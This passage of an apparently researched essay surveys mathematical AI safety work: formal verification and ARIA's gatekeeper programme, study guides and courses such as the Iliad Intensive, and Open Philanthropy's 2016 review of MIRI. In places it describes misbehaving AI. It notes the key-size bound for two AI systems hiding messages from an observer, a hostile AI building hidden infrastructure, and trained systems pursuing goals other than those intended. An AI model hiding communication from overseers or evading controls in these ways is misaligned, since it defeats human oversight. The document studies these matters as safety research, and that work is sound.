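This is a good answer to Rice's theorem, which rules out only an algorithm that gives the right verdict on every program. A gatekeeper that demands proofs will reject some safe programs, but programmers can often rewrite them. For example, the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture could print its result and contain no instruction to open the safe, which would make its safety trivial to prove. Pérez-Acle reaches the compatible conclusion that a gatekeeper can work from a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, as long as it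 doesn't have to classify every program in between.

The reply also weakens Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion. A system could keep changing if it made only changes that came with proofs. He counts this as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness, which is fair, because the system would have to give up safe changes it couldn't prove safe. If it also tried to replace the checker, it would face the Löbian obstacle.

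But Omohundro goes too far when he says that every system that is actually safe has a proof of its safety. He cites Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every structure satisfying the axioms. Consider a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic and opens the safe if it finds one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program never opens the safe, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. A stronger system could, but it could not prove the same about a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in that stronger system.

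A more practical difficulty is stating what to prove. In the forum discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, where Omohundro gave his reply, another participant agreed that programmers could prove their own code secure. But to prove that the code would never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, they would need to describe every way the rest of the world might come to harm, and the participant knew of no technique for doing this. Designing the program differently doesn't help, because the missing information is about other people's computers.

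### Dickson's objections about the physical world

The discussion began with Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which argues that proofs about symbols won't yield strong guarantees about the physical world any time soon. NASA's engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that certain kinds of software fault could not occur, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

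Dickson makes four further objections:

- **Complexity.** To predict whether a new virus would harm people, he argues, a computer would have to simulate a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.
- **Data.** A model also needs to know the starting state. Mapping one millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.
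- **Timing.** AI is good at finding proofs, but the hard part is building models. By the time AI can do that much better than human experts, it may already be dangerous.
- **Identity.** A customer with a proof about a machine still has to know that it describes the machine in front of them, with no hidden parts or manufacturing defects.

Omohundro answered that engineers design bridges by following rules grounded in physics and experiment, without simulating every atom, and that most bridges stand for decades. He suggested writing these rules in Lean so that a computer can check whether a design follows them. Another participant objected that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand, and that somebody who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and still make it fall. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary.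 He proposed proving safety against every action available to a specified class of attackers, but those proofs would require much better models than the design rules provide.

His answer on viruses was stronger. A DNA synthesiser could refuse to make any sequence without a digital signature from an authority that had approved it, and erase its secret keys if somebody tampered with it. The machine wouldn't need to predict what a sequence would do to a human body, so the specification would concern signatures and electronics, which engineers can model far more easily. The proof would stop people from bypassing the authority, but the authority would still have to judge which sequences are safe and could approve a dangerous one by mistake.

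The two sides also disagreed about how strong a guarantee must be. Dickson thought the proposals promised a failure rate of zero, and a reader pointed out that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts a proved limit on the probability of failure. Dickson replied that only a limit very close to zero would be interesting against an attacker. His reply is reasonable if the attacker can try repeatedly, because a synthesiser with a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each independent attempt has a 63% chance of accepting at least one in 100.

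Dalrymple and his co-authors anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This last argument is weaker because, although the theorems of Richens and colleagues suggest that such a system would contain a model, people might not be able to read it. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to consider everything relevant that might go wrong.

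Formal methods can already deal with physical systems. One example from the forum discussion is the formal verification of ACAS X, published in 2015. ACAS X warns pilots about possible collisions, and the US aviation authority has since deployed it. The proofs concern the movement of aircraft, but they cover only part of the problem and assume that each aircraft responds correctly to its instructions and has no mechanical fault.

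### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's ARIA gave the agenda its largest practical test. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI systems. It hoped to offer quantitative guarantees of the kind people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme had three parts: a language and software for models and proofs, machine learning, and applications such as balancing an energy grid. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the machine-learning part.

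ARIA cancelled that award in late 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the money was meant to develop. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable than when the programme began, and he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants.

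According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority, although existing projects would run to completion. The original plan was to show that a system with guarantees could be a much safer way to offer AI than a general chatbot. That plan depended partly on the hypothesis that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved this hypothesis. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director.

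In May 2026 Ammann published the new plan and gave a further reason for the change. The programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, but timely international agreement had become less likely. ARIA now aims to make society more resilient to AI. It moved the £18 million into the proof tools, which it wants fleets of AI agents to use. It also invited some teams to build verified security software and others to attack that software. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team of builders and £2 million to £3 million for the attackers.

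These reasons don't include the physical world proving too hard to model, so the change doesn't confirm Dickson's objections. But the programme will now provide much less evidence about whether they are right. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. In her plan, she also treats Dickson's point about identity as an open problem, since people who didn't produce a proof need a good reason to believe that it describes the system they are using.

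### Cheaper proofs about software

Software suits this approach because a program is already a mathematical object. The obstacle has been the amount of work verification takes. The standard example, seL4, is the small core of an operating system and took 20 person-years to verify. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its 8,700 lines of code needed 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 per line of code. Ammann notes that verified components such as seL4 held up against sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter that carries people.

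In December 2025, Kleppmann forecast in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* reports that AI coding assistants could already write proofs with guidance from human experts, and predicts full automation within years. An assistant's mistakes in a proof do little harm, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs.

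A proof's value depends on the property it establishes. If an AI system proved that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, that would rule out one kind of fault, but it wouldn't cover larger inputs or show that the program gives correct answers. Any comparison of the effort behind such a proof with seL4's 20 person-years should also consider what each proof establishes.

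Proofs about code also assume that the hardware works as described. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their contents. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't protect against this, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to start with the chips.

As proofs become easier to produce, specifications become the main source of mistakes. Ammann expects people to spend their effort checking specifications and assumptions, and part of ARIA's money funds tools that show them counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

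A proof about software that an AI system has written doesn't show how the AI system itself will behave. Verified software can make it harder for an AI system to break into a power station, and Omohundro says this kind of protection is his main aim. In the forum discussion, a participant pointed out that a hostile AI system could instead build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge".

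## What mathematics newcomers are told to learn

No newcomer can study all the mathematics behind the seven agendas. A researcher needs complexity theory to prove what a judge can learn from a debate, and algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, to calculate a learning coefficient exactly. Reading lists and courses have to leave most subjects out, and the people who wrote them chose subjects according to what they expected researchers to do.

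| Subject | Agendas that use it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and statistics | All seven | Expected utility, estimates, limits on risk |
| Linear algebra and calculus | Singular learning theory, heuristic arguments | Describing layers of a network and how training changes them |
| Logic and computability | Agent foundations, guaranteed safe AI | Löb's theorem, and what no verifier can decide |
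| Game theory | Agent foundations, debate | Programs that read each other's code, and rewards for honest argument |
| Learning theory | Learning-theoretic agenda | Bounds on regret |
| Convex geometry | Learning-theoretic agenda | Sets of probability distributions |
| Causal graphs | What capable agents must represent | Predicting the results of interventions |
| Information theory | What capable agents must represent | The conditions for a natural latent |
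| Algebraic geometry | Singular learning theory | Exact learning coefficients |
| Random processes | Singular learning theory, guaranteed safe AI | Sampling near a trained network, and certificates such as the hovering drone's |
| Complexity theory | Debate | Which questions a judge with little time can settle |
| Proof assistants | Guaranteed safe AI, agent foundations | Proofs that a computer can check |

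### Three reading lists

MIRI's early course list included anything that seemed somewhat relevant, from functional programming and numerical analysis to quantum computing. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares cut the list to what students needed to follow MIRI's own papers. He begins with set theory, computability, logic and probability, then covers MIRI's research problems, such as decision theory. He advises students to choose one problem and study it in depth, and asks them not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away".

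The first version of his guide had no textbook on AI. Critics used an analogy with search algorithms to argue that this was a mistake. If every junction in a maze has ten exits and the goal is six junctions away, a search from the start may have to examine about a million routes, whereas two searches that begin at opposite ends and meet in the middle examine about 2,000. The critics wanted researchers to work in the same way, both from theory towards usable systems and from usable systems back to theory. MIRI replied that nobody had a formal definition of safe behaviour to search back from, and that it was still looking for one. It later added an AI textbook for context.

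The guide is out of date. Soares still tells readers that no formal theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty exists, although Garrabrant and his co-authors published one in 2016. In March 2019 MIRI added a warning that it had only lightly updated the guide since 2015, and that it now encouraged programmers to apply for its engineering jobs, which didn't require knowledge of its research. In June 2022 MIRI added that it was hiring less, and referred people with questions to a researcher at another organisation.

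The 2019 note also includes advice from Garrabrant that has lasted better. He had found the introductory class in every branch of mathematics helpful and the later classes much less so. He also suggested learning enough to understand all fixed point theorems. A fixed point is something that a given operation leaves unchanged, and theorems about fixed points appear throughout agent foundations. The self-referring sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem is a fixed point, and so are the prices of a logical inductor.

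RAISE, a project that built online courses on AI safety, designed a slower route to the same material. Its prerequisites course had 20 levels, covering only logic and proof, set theory, and computability. The last level covered Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the diagonal lemma, which is used to construct the self-referring sentence in Löb's proof. A student who finished all 20 levels would have been ready to start on agent foundations, but would have learned no probability and nothing about neural networks. RAISE had planned to add more subjects, but after reflecting on criticism it discontinued the course and all its other projects.

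John Wentworth, who co-wrote *Natural Latents*, recommends breadth in his study guide. He wants students to learn linear algebra, probability and calculus, then sample many applied subjects, including mathematical finance, economics and cell biology. He would skip introductory courses in real analysis, abstract algebra and topology, because intermediate courses usually review the useful parts. Some mathematically trained readers objected that these subjects are the foundations of modern mathematics, and that serious work in probability depends on analysis. When a student asked how to get a feel for the mathematics of agency, Wentworth doubted that anyone had good answers yet, and recommended *Embedded Agency* as the best account of the problems he knew of. Another reader replied that the subject was too undeveloped to appear in any curriculum.

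### The Iliad Intensive

By 2026 there was a written curriculum. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, ran its first month-long Intensive in London that April. Students attended from 10am to 6pm, five days a week, with about 6.5 hours of learning a day. They had lectures, reading, discussions, exercises and coding, with a new topic each day. Iliad gave each student $5,000 for travel and housing.

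The 20 or so topics fall into five clusters:

- **Alignment.** What the problem is, how AI companies approach it in practice, and how a system can learn what people want.
- **Learning.** Why neural networks generalise, with separate days on singular learning theory, on the course of training, and on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data.
- **Abstractions and interpretability.** Basic machine-learning engineering, reverse-engineering of networks, the internal states needed for good prediction, and natural latents.
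- **Agency.** Reinforcement learning, AIXI, agent foundations and world models.
- **Safety guarantees and their limits.** Debate, hidden messages and backdoors, and proofs about networks, leading up to ARC's heuristic arguments.

The day on learning what people want gives a good idea of the level. AI companies often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the course, students prove that this recovers the right objective if people make mistakes in one particular way, called Boltzmann rationality. Under that assumption, someone whose utilities for answers A and B are $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ chooses A with probability

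$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(A)-u(B))}}.$$

If she chooses A 73% of the time, A must be worth about 1 unit more to her than B. Students then consider how real people depart from the formula, for instance when they can't judge a complicated answer. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem makes this sort of extra assumption necessary.

The day on hidden messages has a similarly exact result. For two AI systems to hide a message in ordinary-looking text so that no observer can detect it, however much computing power it has, they must share a secret key with at least as much entropy as the message. To hide 100 random bits, they need a key of at least 100 bits. In practice, a shorter key can be enough if the observer has limited computing power.

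The published course materials list deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory, some theoretical computer science and general mathematical maturity as prerequisites. Iliad mainly looks for people with degrees in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, but its admissions standard in April was lower than this suggests. It admitted 16 of 40 applicants, and told a later enquirer who had taken courses in calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis that they would probably have got in.

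Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) says that applicants to the later programmes "will be selected on the basis of estimated mathematical strength". Iliad scheduled Intensives for August through November, alternating between Berkeley and London, and a three-month research fellowship that pays $6,000 a month.

Iliad reports that participants in April generally liked the course and recommended it, but that the teaching was uneven and the choice of topics didn't convince everyone. A reader of the published materials disputed their claim that any agent which reliably avoids being exploited must behave as if it had a utility function. The objection has some merit. Suppose an agent prefers a full tank of petrol to a nearly full one, but can't compare either with a concert ticket. It might swap the full tank for the ticket, then the ticket for the nearly full tank, and end up worse off. It can avoid this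 by never accepting anything worse than what it previously gave up. Yet no utility function represents its preferences, because the ticket would have to be worth exactly as much as both tanks, which it values differently. Students examine what happens when such assumptions are dropped on the day about idealised agency, but a newcomer who read only the disputed passage would think the theorem was stronger than it is.

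### Proofs and programs

Iliad describes its Intensive as having "more math and less coding" than ARENA, the best-known course on the engineering side of AI safety. ARENA's students build and train neural networks, then study how they work internally. On the Intensive's reinforcement learning day, students could choose between ARENA's exercises and a set of proofs.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step, and each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The total value $V$ of its future rewards satisfies the Bellman equation

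$$V=1+0.9\,V.$$

A student doing ARENA's exercises would write a program that starts from a guess, such as 0, and keeps putting the latest guess into the right-hand side. This gives 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and so on. A student doing the proofs would solve the equation, which gives $V=10$, and show why the program's guesses approach that value. Each pass multiplies the error by 0.9, so after 44 passes the guess is within 0.1 of 10. The same argument works for any number of states and is one of Garrabrant's fixed point theorems.

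For several years the demand was mostly for programmers. In 2021 Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, argued that safety research was short of good engineers, who could be useful without a background in AI safety. This fitted the experimental work that had come to dominate the field, and MIRI had itself been recruiting engineers in 2019. In 2026 several organisations are again looking for mathematicians, including those with university posts.

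### Recruiting established mathematicians

Professors of mathematics already know linear algebra, but they may not know which questions to work on. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute held a six-week focus period in late 2025 because, it said, many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point". Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson organised it. Kosoy gave seven talks, Marcus Hutter lectured on AIXI, and one session was called "Making sense of alignment agendas". A residency in London followed in January 2026. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* describes six weeks of full-time work with mentors, after which participants were meant to find philanthropic funding and start their own groups.

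The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Tsimerman co-founded, is the most ambitious of these efforts. It plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, with an initial $10 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026). The first full semester begins in January 2027. Tsimerman told Be Giant that the institute would use seminars and working groups to teach visitors existing theories quickly. He says it would be "thrilled to be scooped", and it will publish lecture notes and blog posts when peer review would take too long.

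Newcomers can start even faster with Levine's survey, which sorts problems by field so that a probabilist or an algebraist can turn straight to their own section. He launched the MAIS (Math for AI Safety) repository alongside the survey as a public collection of open problems, organised into eight research agendas. Claude and GPT had generated most of the problems. Anyone can submit a solution or a new problem. A companion site, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, collects relevant Lean proofs and records verdicts on submitted solutions.

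Some of the problems require little background. One concerns the way a network may represent more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Overlaps cause interference and make the features harder for people to pick out. For two directions of length 1, the overlap is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. Levine asks whether penalising the *average* squared overlap during training reduces the *largest* overlap.

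Suppose four features share two neurons, so their directions lie in a plane. They could point north, south, east and west. Two of the six pairs then point in opposite directions and overlap by 1, and the other four don't overlap, so the average squared overlap is 1/3. Alternatively, the four directions could lie along lines 45 degrees apart. Four pairs then have a squared overlap of 1/2 and two have none, so the average is still 1/3, but the largest overlap falls from 1 to 0.71. The penalty is the same for both arrangements, so whether it helps must depend on how it interacts with the rest of the training loss. A second-year student could follow this, although the full problem is harder.

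### How long to prepare

Wentworth spent five or six years learning the material on his list, starting in high school. He doubted that anyone could shorten this by more than a year or two without much better study materials, though he thought it plausible that some people could go twice as fast outside college. A high-school student who began now would finish in about 2031. People who expect AI to overtake human researchers before then conclude that newcomers should find a project and learn only what it requires. One reader of Wentworth's guide thought that nobody could cover the whole list in a reasonable time and that students would do better to find a mentor.

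A mathematician who blogs as alkjash gives established mathematicians similar advice. He suggests that they start a reading group, contact their university's AI safety group, or join a fellowship lasting a few months. Students who start from a project at least know which theory they need, though the project can still require advanced mathematics. One that the Cambridge AI Safety Hub advertised in 2026 used linear logic and category theory, up to adjunctions and monads.

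Others think that hurried preparation leads to shallow work. One of Wentworth's readers warned that people who study only the basics of every subject get into the habit of ignoring details. MATS pairs newcomers with mentors for a first research project. For its theory track, it is looking for "deep mathematical maturity", on the grounds that experiments alone may not solve the hardest problems. It has launched a residency of 6 to 24 months because foundational problems often require years of sustained work.

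The field's own record gives this side some support. The bounded version of Löb's theorem, the main theorem about prover-estimator debate and the announced result about looser natural latents all had errors of detail. The people who made these errors were well trained, so more study doesn't guarantee that researchers will avoid them, but it does produce more people who can find them.

How much a newcomer should prepare probably depends on whether the problem already has a precise statement. If it does, as in the repository, the newcomer can see from the statement what to learn. Somebody trying to define a goal or an agent can't know in advance which part of mathematics will help, so Wentworth's and Garrabrant's advice to sample widely makes most sense there.

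There is hardly any evidence about which kind of preparation works. MATS (2026) reports that, of the people who finished its programme before 2025, 80% work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. These are good results, but MATS picks able and committed applicants, many of whom might have entered the field anyway. The figures also cover all its tracks, most of which aren't mathematical, and aren't broken down by what participants had studied. Iliad's first students finished only in May 2026, too recently to say much about their careers.

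### What is left to learn

AI systems can now prove research-level theorems, so a newcomer may reasonably ask why they should spend years learning to do the same. alkjash says he has become more excited about the field because language models "can now think about all the matrix multiplication for us". He thinks people now contribute mostly research taste, the ability to choose the right questions and formalise them well, and he claims that nobody has better taste than mathematicians.

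That may be too generous, because mathematicians mostly develop their taste on problems they value for beauty or depth, and a beautiful theorem can be useless for controlling an AI system. Levine calls mathematicians *artisanal* if they prove theorems by hand for the sake of understanding and beauty, *industrial* if they work with AI, and *civic* if they choose problems for their benefit to humanity. One person can be all three, but years of artisanal training don't by themselves teach anyone to judge which theorems would help.

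Levine's own work suggests what that judgement involves. He had an AI model read about 100 safety papers and summarise the techniques in each, which would have taken a newcomer months. He then extensively edited the drafts it wrote. He also decided that the AI audit of the open problems should check whether each one was really open, was well posed and plausibly mattered for safety. He advises newcomers to choose a problem in a language they already know and reduce it to the simplest interesting case.

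The people who run the programmes haven't concluded that mathematical training is obsolete. Iliad made mathematical strength its basis for selection in the same year that AI began to settle famous problems. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October 2026. They recommended, in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), giving priority to training students and early-career mathematicians, and having subject experts guide the building of libraries of formal proofs. All of these people have an interest in mathematics being useful, so their agreement is weak evidence that it will remain so.

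A better reason to keep learning mathematics is that it helps people notice bad specifications. An engineer who has never seen a proof by cases might accept "budget − spending ≥ 0" as a specification because Lean verifies the proof. Someone who habitually tries small numbers would put in 5 and 10 and see the problem. This habit takes much less than six years to learn and doesn't require being able to prove anything difficult. It is less clear how people will learn to invent good definitions, because they have mostly learned this by struggling with proofs that an AI system could now write.

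## How much rigour the field needs

Researchers disagree about how much of AI safety requires proof, and the answer partly determines how much mathematics newcomers should learn. Suppose a company wants an AI system to run a national power grid and must first show that this is safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro would ask for a proof that the system meets its specification, because a proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of. Dalrymple and his co-authors would also accept a proved limit on the probability of harm.

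In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with a reviewer that people will most likely be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. He wanted instead a principled understanding of how a system reasons, and doubted that anyone could make its reasoning reliable without that understanding.

Others think theory should follow experiment. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, wrote in 2016 that safety research would probably work best in close contact with the latest machine learning. Theorists then have real systems to explain, and they soon find out when an idea fails. But Ngo (2026) argues in *What just happened?* that this approach had a drawback. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, says that researchers there justified some of the work that led to ChatGPT as alignment research, and so helped speed up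 the technology they were worried about.

A fourth position is that present methods are enough if companies test and monitor their systems well. The best evidence for it comes from Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which reports that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable. Yet the same post says the improvement isn't enough to match the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) also describes progress with language models as encouraging, but guesses that only 10–20% of the work is done and says it is unlikely to be finished in time. A company that relied on present methods for AI running the power grid would have to notice every serious failure early enough to repair it.

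### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

These views clashed in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI. MIRI chose five recent results it considered noteworthy, including a draft by Kosoy and the then unpublished work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, assessed it. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

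The advisers found most of MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. In total, it was about what they would expect from an intelligent graduate student working without a supervisor for one to three years. They mostly doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for safety, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, that scenario looks much more likely.

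Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. It gave that much partly because it didn't fully trust its own assessment of MIRI's research. MIRI had worked on AI risks for years when few others did, and it was hard to find anyone clearly qualified to judge the results.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the detailed objections. One of the reviewed papers, *Inductive Coherence*, set a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and gave an algorithm that meets it. A professor asked why the properties in the definition were the "right" ones. The algorithm's running time also grows doubly exponentially. If stage $n$ takes $2^{2^n}$ steps, stage 6 takes centuries at a billion steps a second. The reviewer suspected that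 someone who stopped the algorithm early would have no general way to tell how far the current probability was from its final value.

One of the advisers questioned whether the definition had much to do with safety. A system can miss a pattern and still be safe if it knows how unsure it is. The definition also allows a system to be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as more computation would correct the mistake, and such a system can be dangerous.

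The adviser preferred research like that on double Q-learning, in which a little theory explained a fault in a reinforcement learning method already in wide use and showed how to fix it. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and a program's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The program picks the action with the higher estimate. That estimate is 1 three times in four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5, which is too high. Double Q-learning picks the action using one set of estimates and values it using another. If the two sets are independent, the estimated value averages 0, which is correct.

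Reviewers had a higher opinion of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who used a proof assistant to implement parametric polymorphism. This technique lets every generation of a self-improving system use the same logic. The external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. But both advisers who reviewed the paper doubted that practical AI systems would face the problem it addressed, and one expected those systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb.

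Soares had written that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called a third paper's main theorem incorrect. Another reviewer then found several problems in its proof, but suspected that they could be fixed. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

### MIRI's answers

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. Soares agreed that neither paper on logical uncertainty was compelling by itself. *Inductive Coherence* respects logical relations, so two mutually exclusive statements get probabilities that sum to at most 1. The other paper's method learns from patterns, so it gives a distant digit of π the same probability of being a 5 as a 3. The simplest ways to achieve these two aims were incompatible, and attempts to achieve both led to logical induction.

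Soares also defended the slow algorithm as progress because it would eventually finish, whereas earlier ideals of reasoning could not be computed at all. He told the reviewer who expected AI to use rules of thumb that if those rules approximate a method that doesn't work, they probably won't work well either. He thought research like the work on double Q-learning was worthwhile, but that others would do it without MIRI.

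Yudkowsky had sent his view before the reviews. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, which would look obvious afterwards. He saw a difficult proof as a sign that researchers were still confused. He thought the main benefit of their work was to state problems so clearly that other people could see they were unsolved. This is a sensible aim, but it makes progress hard for outsiders to judge, because a reviewer can check a proof much more easily than an increase in clarity.

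Soares traced most of the disagreement to two judgements. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning very capable systems without a principled understanding of them, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. The second judgement looks wrong so far, since the leading systems are still neural networks that nobody fully understands.

Open Philanthropy (2017) later increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance. That one review had so much influence because hardly anyone else with those qualifications had been as enthusiastic.

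### Dewey's doubts

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) explained his reservations about agent foundations. He agreed that people might be unable to intervene once some AI systems became capable enough, and that some mistakes in their design would be catastrophic. But he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in an actual AI system. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI claimed much more than inspiration.

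Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after taking other approaches into account. He thought the most promising alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. He quoted Christiano's argument that such a system needn't understand people perfectly, since even a vague idea of what they want is enough to know that they don't want to be killed.

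In the discussion, Soares said he didn't think an advanced AI's code would have to be bug-free or proven safe. He was worried about early design choices that seem minor but later prove very hard to undo. His example was the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. A program that copies text without checking the length can run past the space reserved for it, and attackers still exploit this. Soares thought the most likely failures were that a team couldn't build an advanced AI at all, or that it could easily see its system was misaligned but couldn't fix it in a reasonable time.

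Another participant suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had looked for faults in it. Christiano replied that it was concrete enough to criticise, and that so far its problems seemed likely to arise for MIRI's approach too.

Since then, developers have trained language models on human writing and human feedback, which is closer to Dewey's preferred approach than to MIRI's. But his safety argument depends on people endorsing the individual reasoning steps. Developers now also reward models for correct results, and newer models can increasingly reason without writing their steps down, so people cannot check every step.

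Dewey still wanted agent foundations to continue at about its existing size. He thought that even a 10% chance that the work would be very helpful justified some support, especially because few other funders or researchers were likely to take it up.

### If time is short

By 2023 Yudkowsky, once the best-known advocate of this research, thought there was too little time left for it to make much difference. MIRI itself turned to policy and public communication in 2024. The safety researcher David Manheim called Yudkowsky's conclusion premature, for several reasons:

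- Time may not be short. Governments might slow development down, and theory would then have longer to produce results.
- Aligning systems about as capable as people may not be enough. Human oversight and policy might keep those systems in check for a decade or two, but Manheim expected much more capable systems to need better theory.
- Mathematicians who work on safety aren't necessarily taking people or money from more urgent work, since many of them would be less useful in machine learning.
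- The research is unlikely to make AI more capable.

One reader objected to the last claim, having kept several ideas private for over a year because they seemed useful for building more capable AI. A theory of how agents plan, for example, might help someone build a better planner.

Manheim's first reason is sound up to a point, because nobody can be sure how much time is left. AI can now shorten the time a theory takes to develop, but it may also shorten the time before the theory is needed. Theorists gain from this only if their work speeds up more than AI development does.

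### Three objections to formal theory

The advisers' doubts about ideal reasoners apply to much of the field, since its theorems often describe agents with unlimited computing power, while companies train networks. The usual reply is that physics also began with simplified cases. But a simplified theory is useful only if something in it carries over to real systems, and limits carry over more reliably than promises. Carnot's theory of ideal heat engines implies that no engine, however well built, can do better than an ideal one. Between steam at 500 degrees above absolute zero and surroundings at 300, no engine can turn more than

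$$1-\frac{300}{500}=40\%$$

of the heat into work. The theory doesn't guarantee that any particular engine will reach 40%. Similarly, if no observer can recover a goal from behaviour without further assumptions, that limit also applies to every practical observer. A proof that an ideal agent has low regret says nothing about a network until somebody shows that the network resembles the agent.

The professor who asked whether MIRI had chosen the "right" properties raised a separate difficulty. No proof can establish that a definition captures what people meant. But proofs can show what follows from a definition, and people can reject the definition if they don't like the consequences. The simple fixes for the pizza drone's stop button all have consequences that people would reject. Theorems can also support a definition. Logical induction is more convincing because one criterion about traders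 implies many properties that people already wanted. The strength of this evidence depends on whether people had thought of the important properties.

Theorists can also make their concepts precise too early. Dewey thought it plausible that the axioms they chose would belong to a very different framework from the one that best describes early advanced AI. Theorists also have a reason to study systems they can prove theorems about, which helps explain why so many of their agents are idealised. Soares's example of C counts against his argument here, since the designers' choice was precise and programmers have had to live with it for decades.

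However, vague concepts can mislead people for even longer, because they are hard to prove wrong. The first definition of stability in prover-estimator debate was precise enough for three other researchers to find its error and replace the definition. A wrong definition does little harm while only a few theorists use it. It does more harm once companies train systems on it or regulators write it into rules, so it makes sense to demand much more evidence at that point.

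### Did theory anticipate real failures?

Part of Manheim's defence was that machine-learning researchers were studying problems that foundational work had identified years earlier. When readers asked for examples, he named goal misgeneralization, which he said researchers had predicted and investigated as Goodhart's law. Under this law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

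The match isn't very close. In the coin game, the researchers rewarded exactly what they wanted, but moving right earned the reward just as well throughout training. A better candidate is a 2019 paper in which Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and others warned that a trained system might pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. Langosco and colleagues cite it, so the warning probably helped them decide what to look for. But the warning was an argument in words, and no theorem predicted that the agent would ignore the coin.

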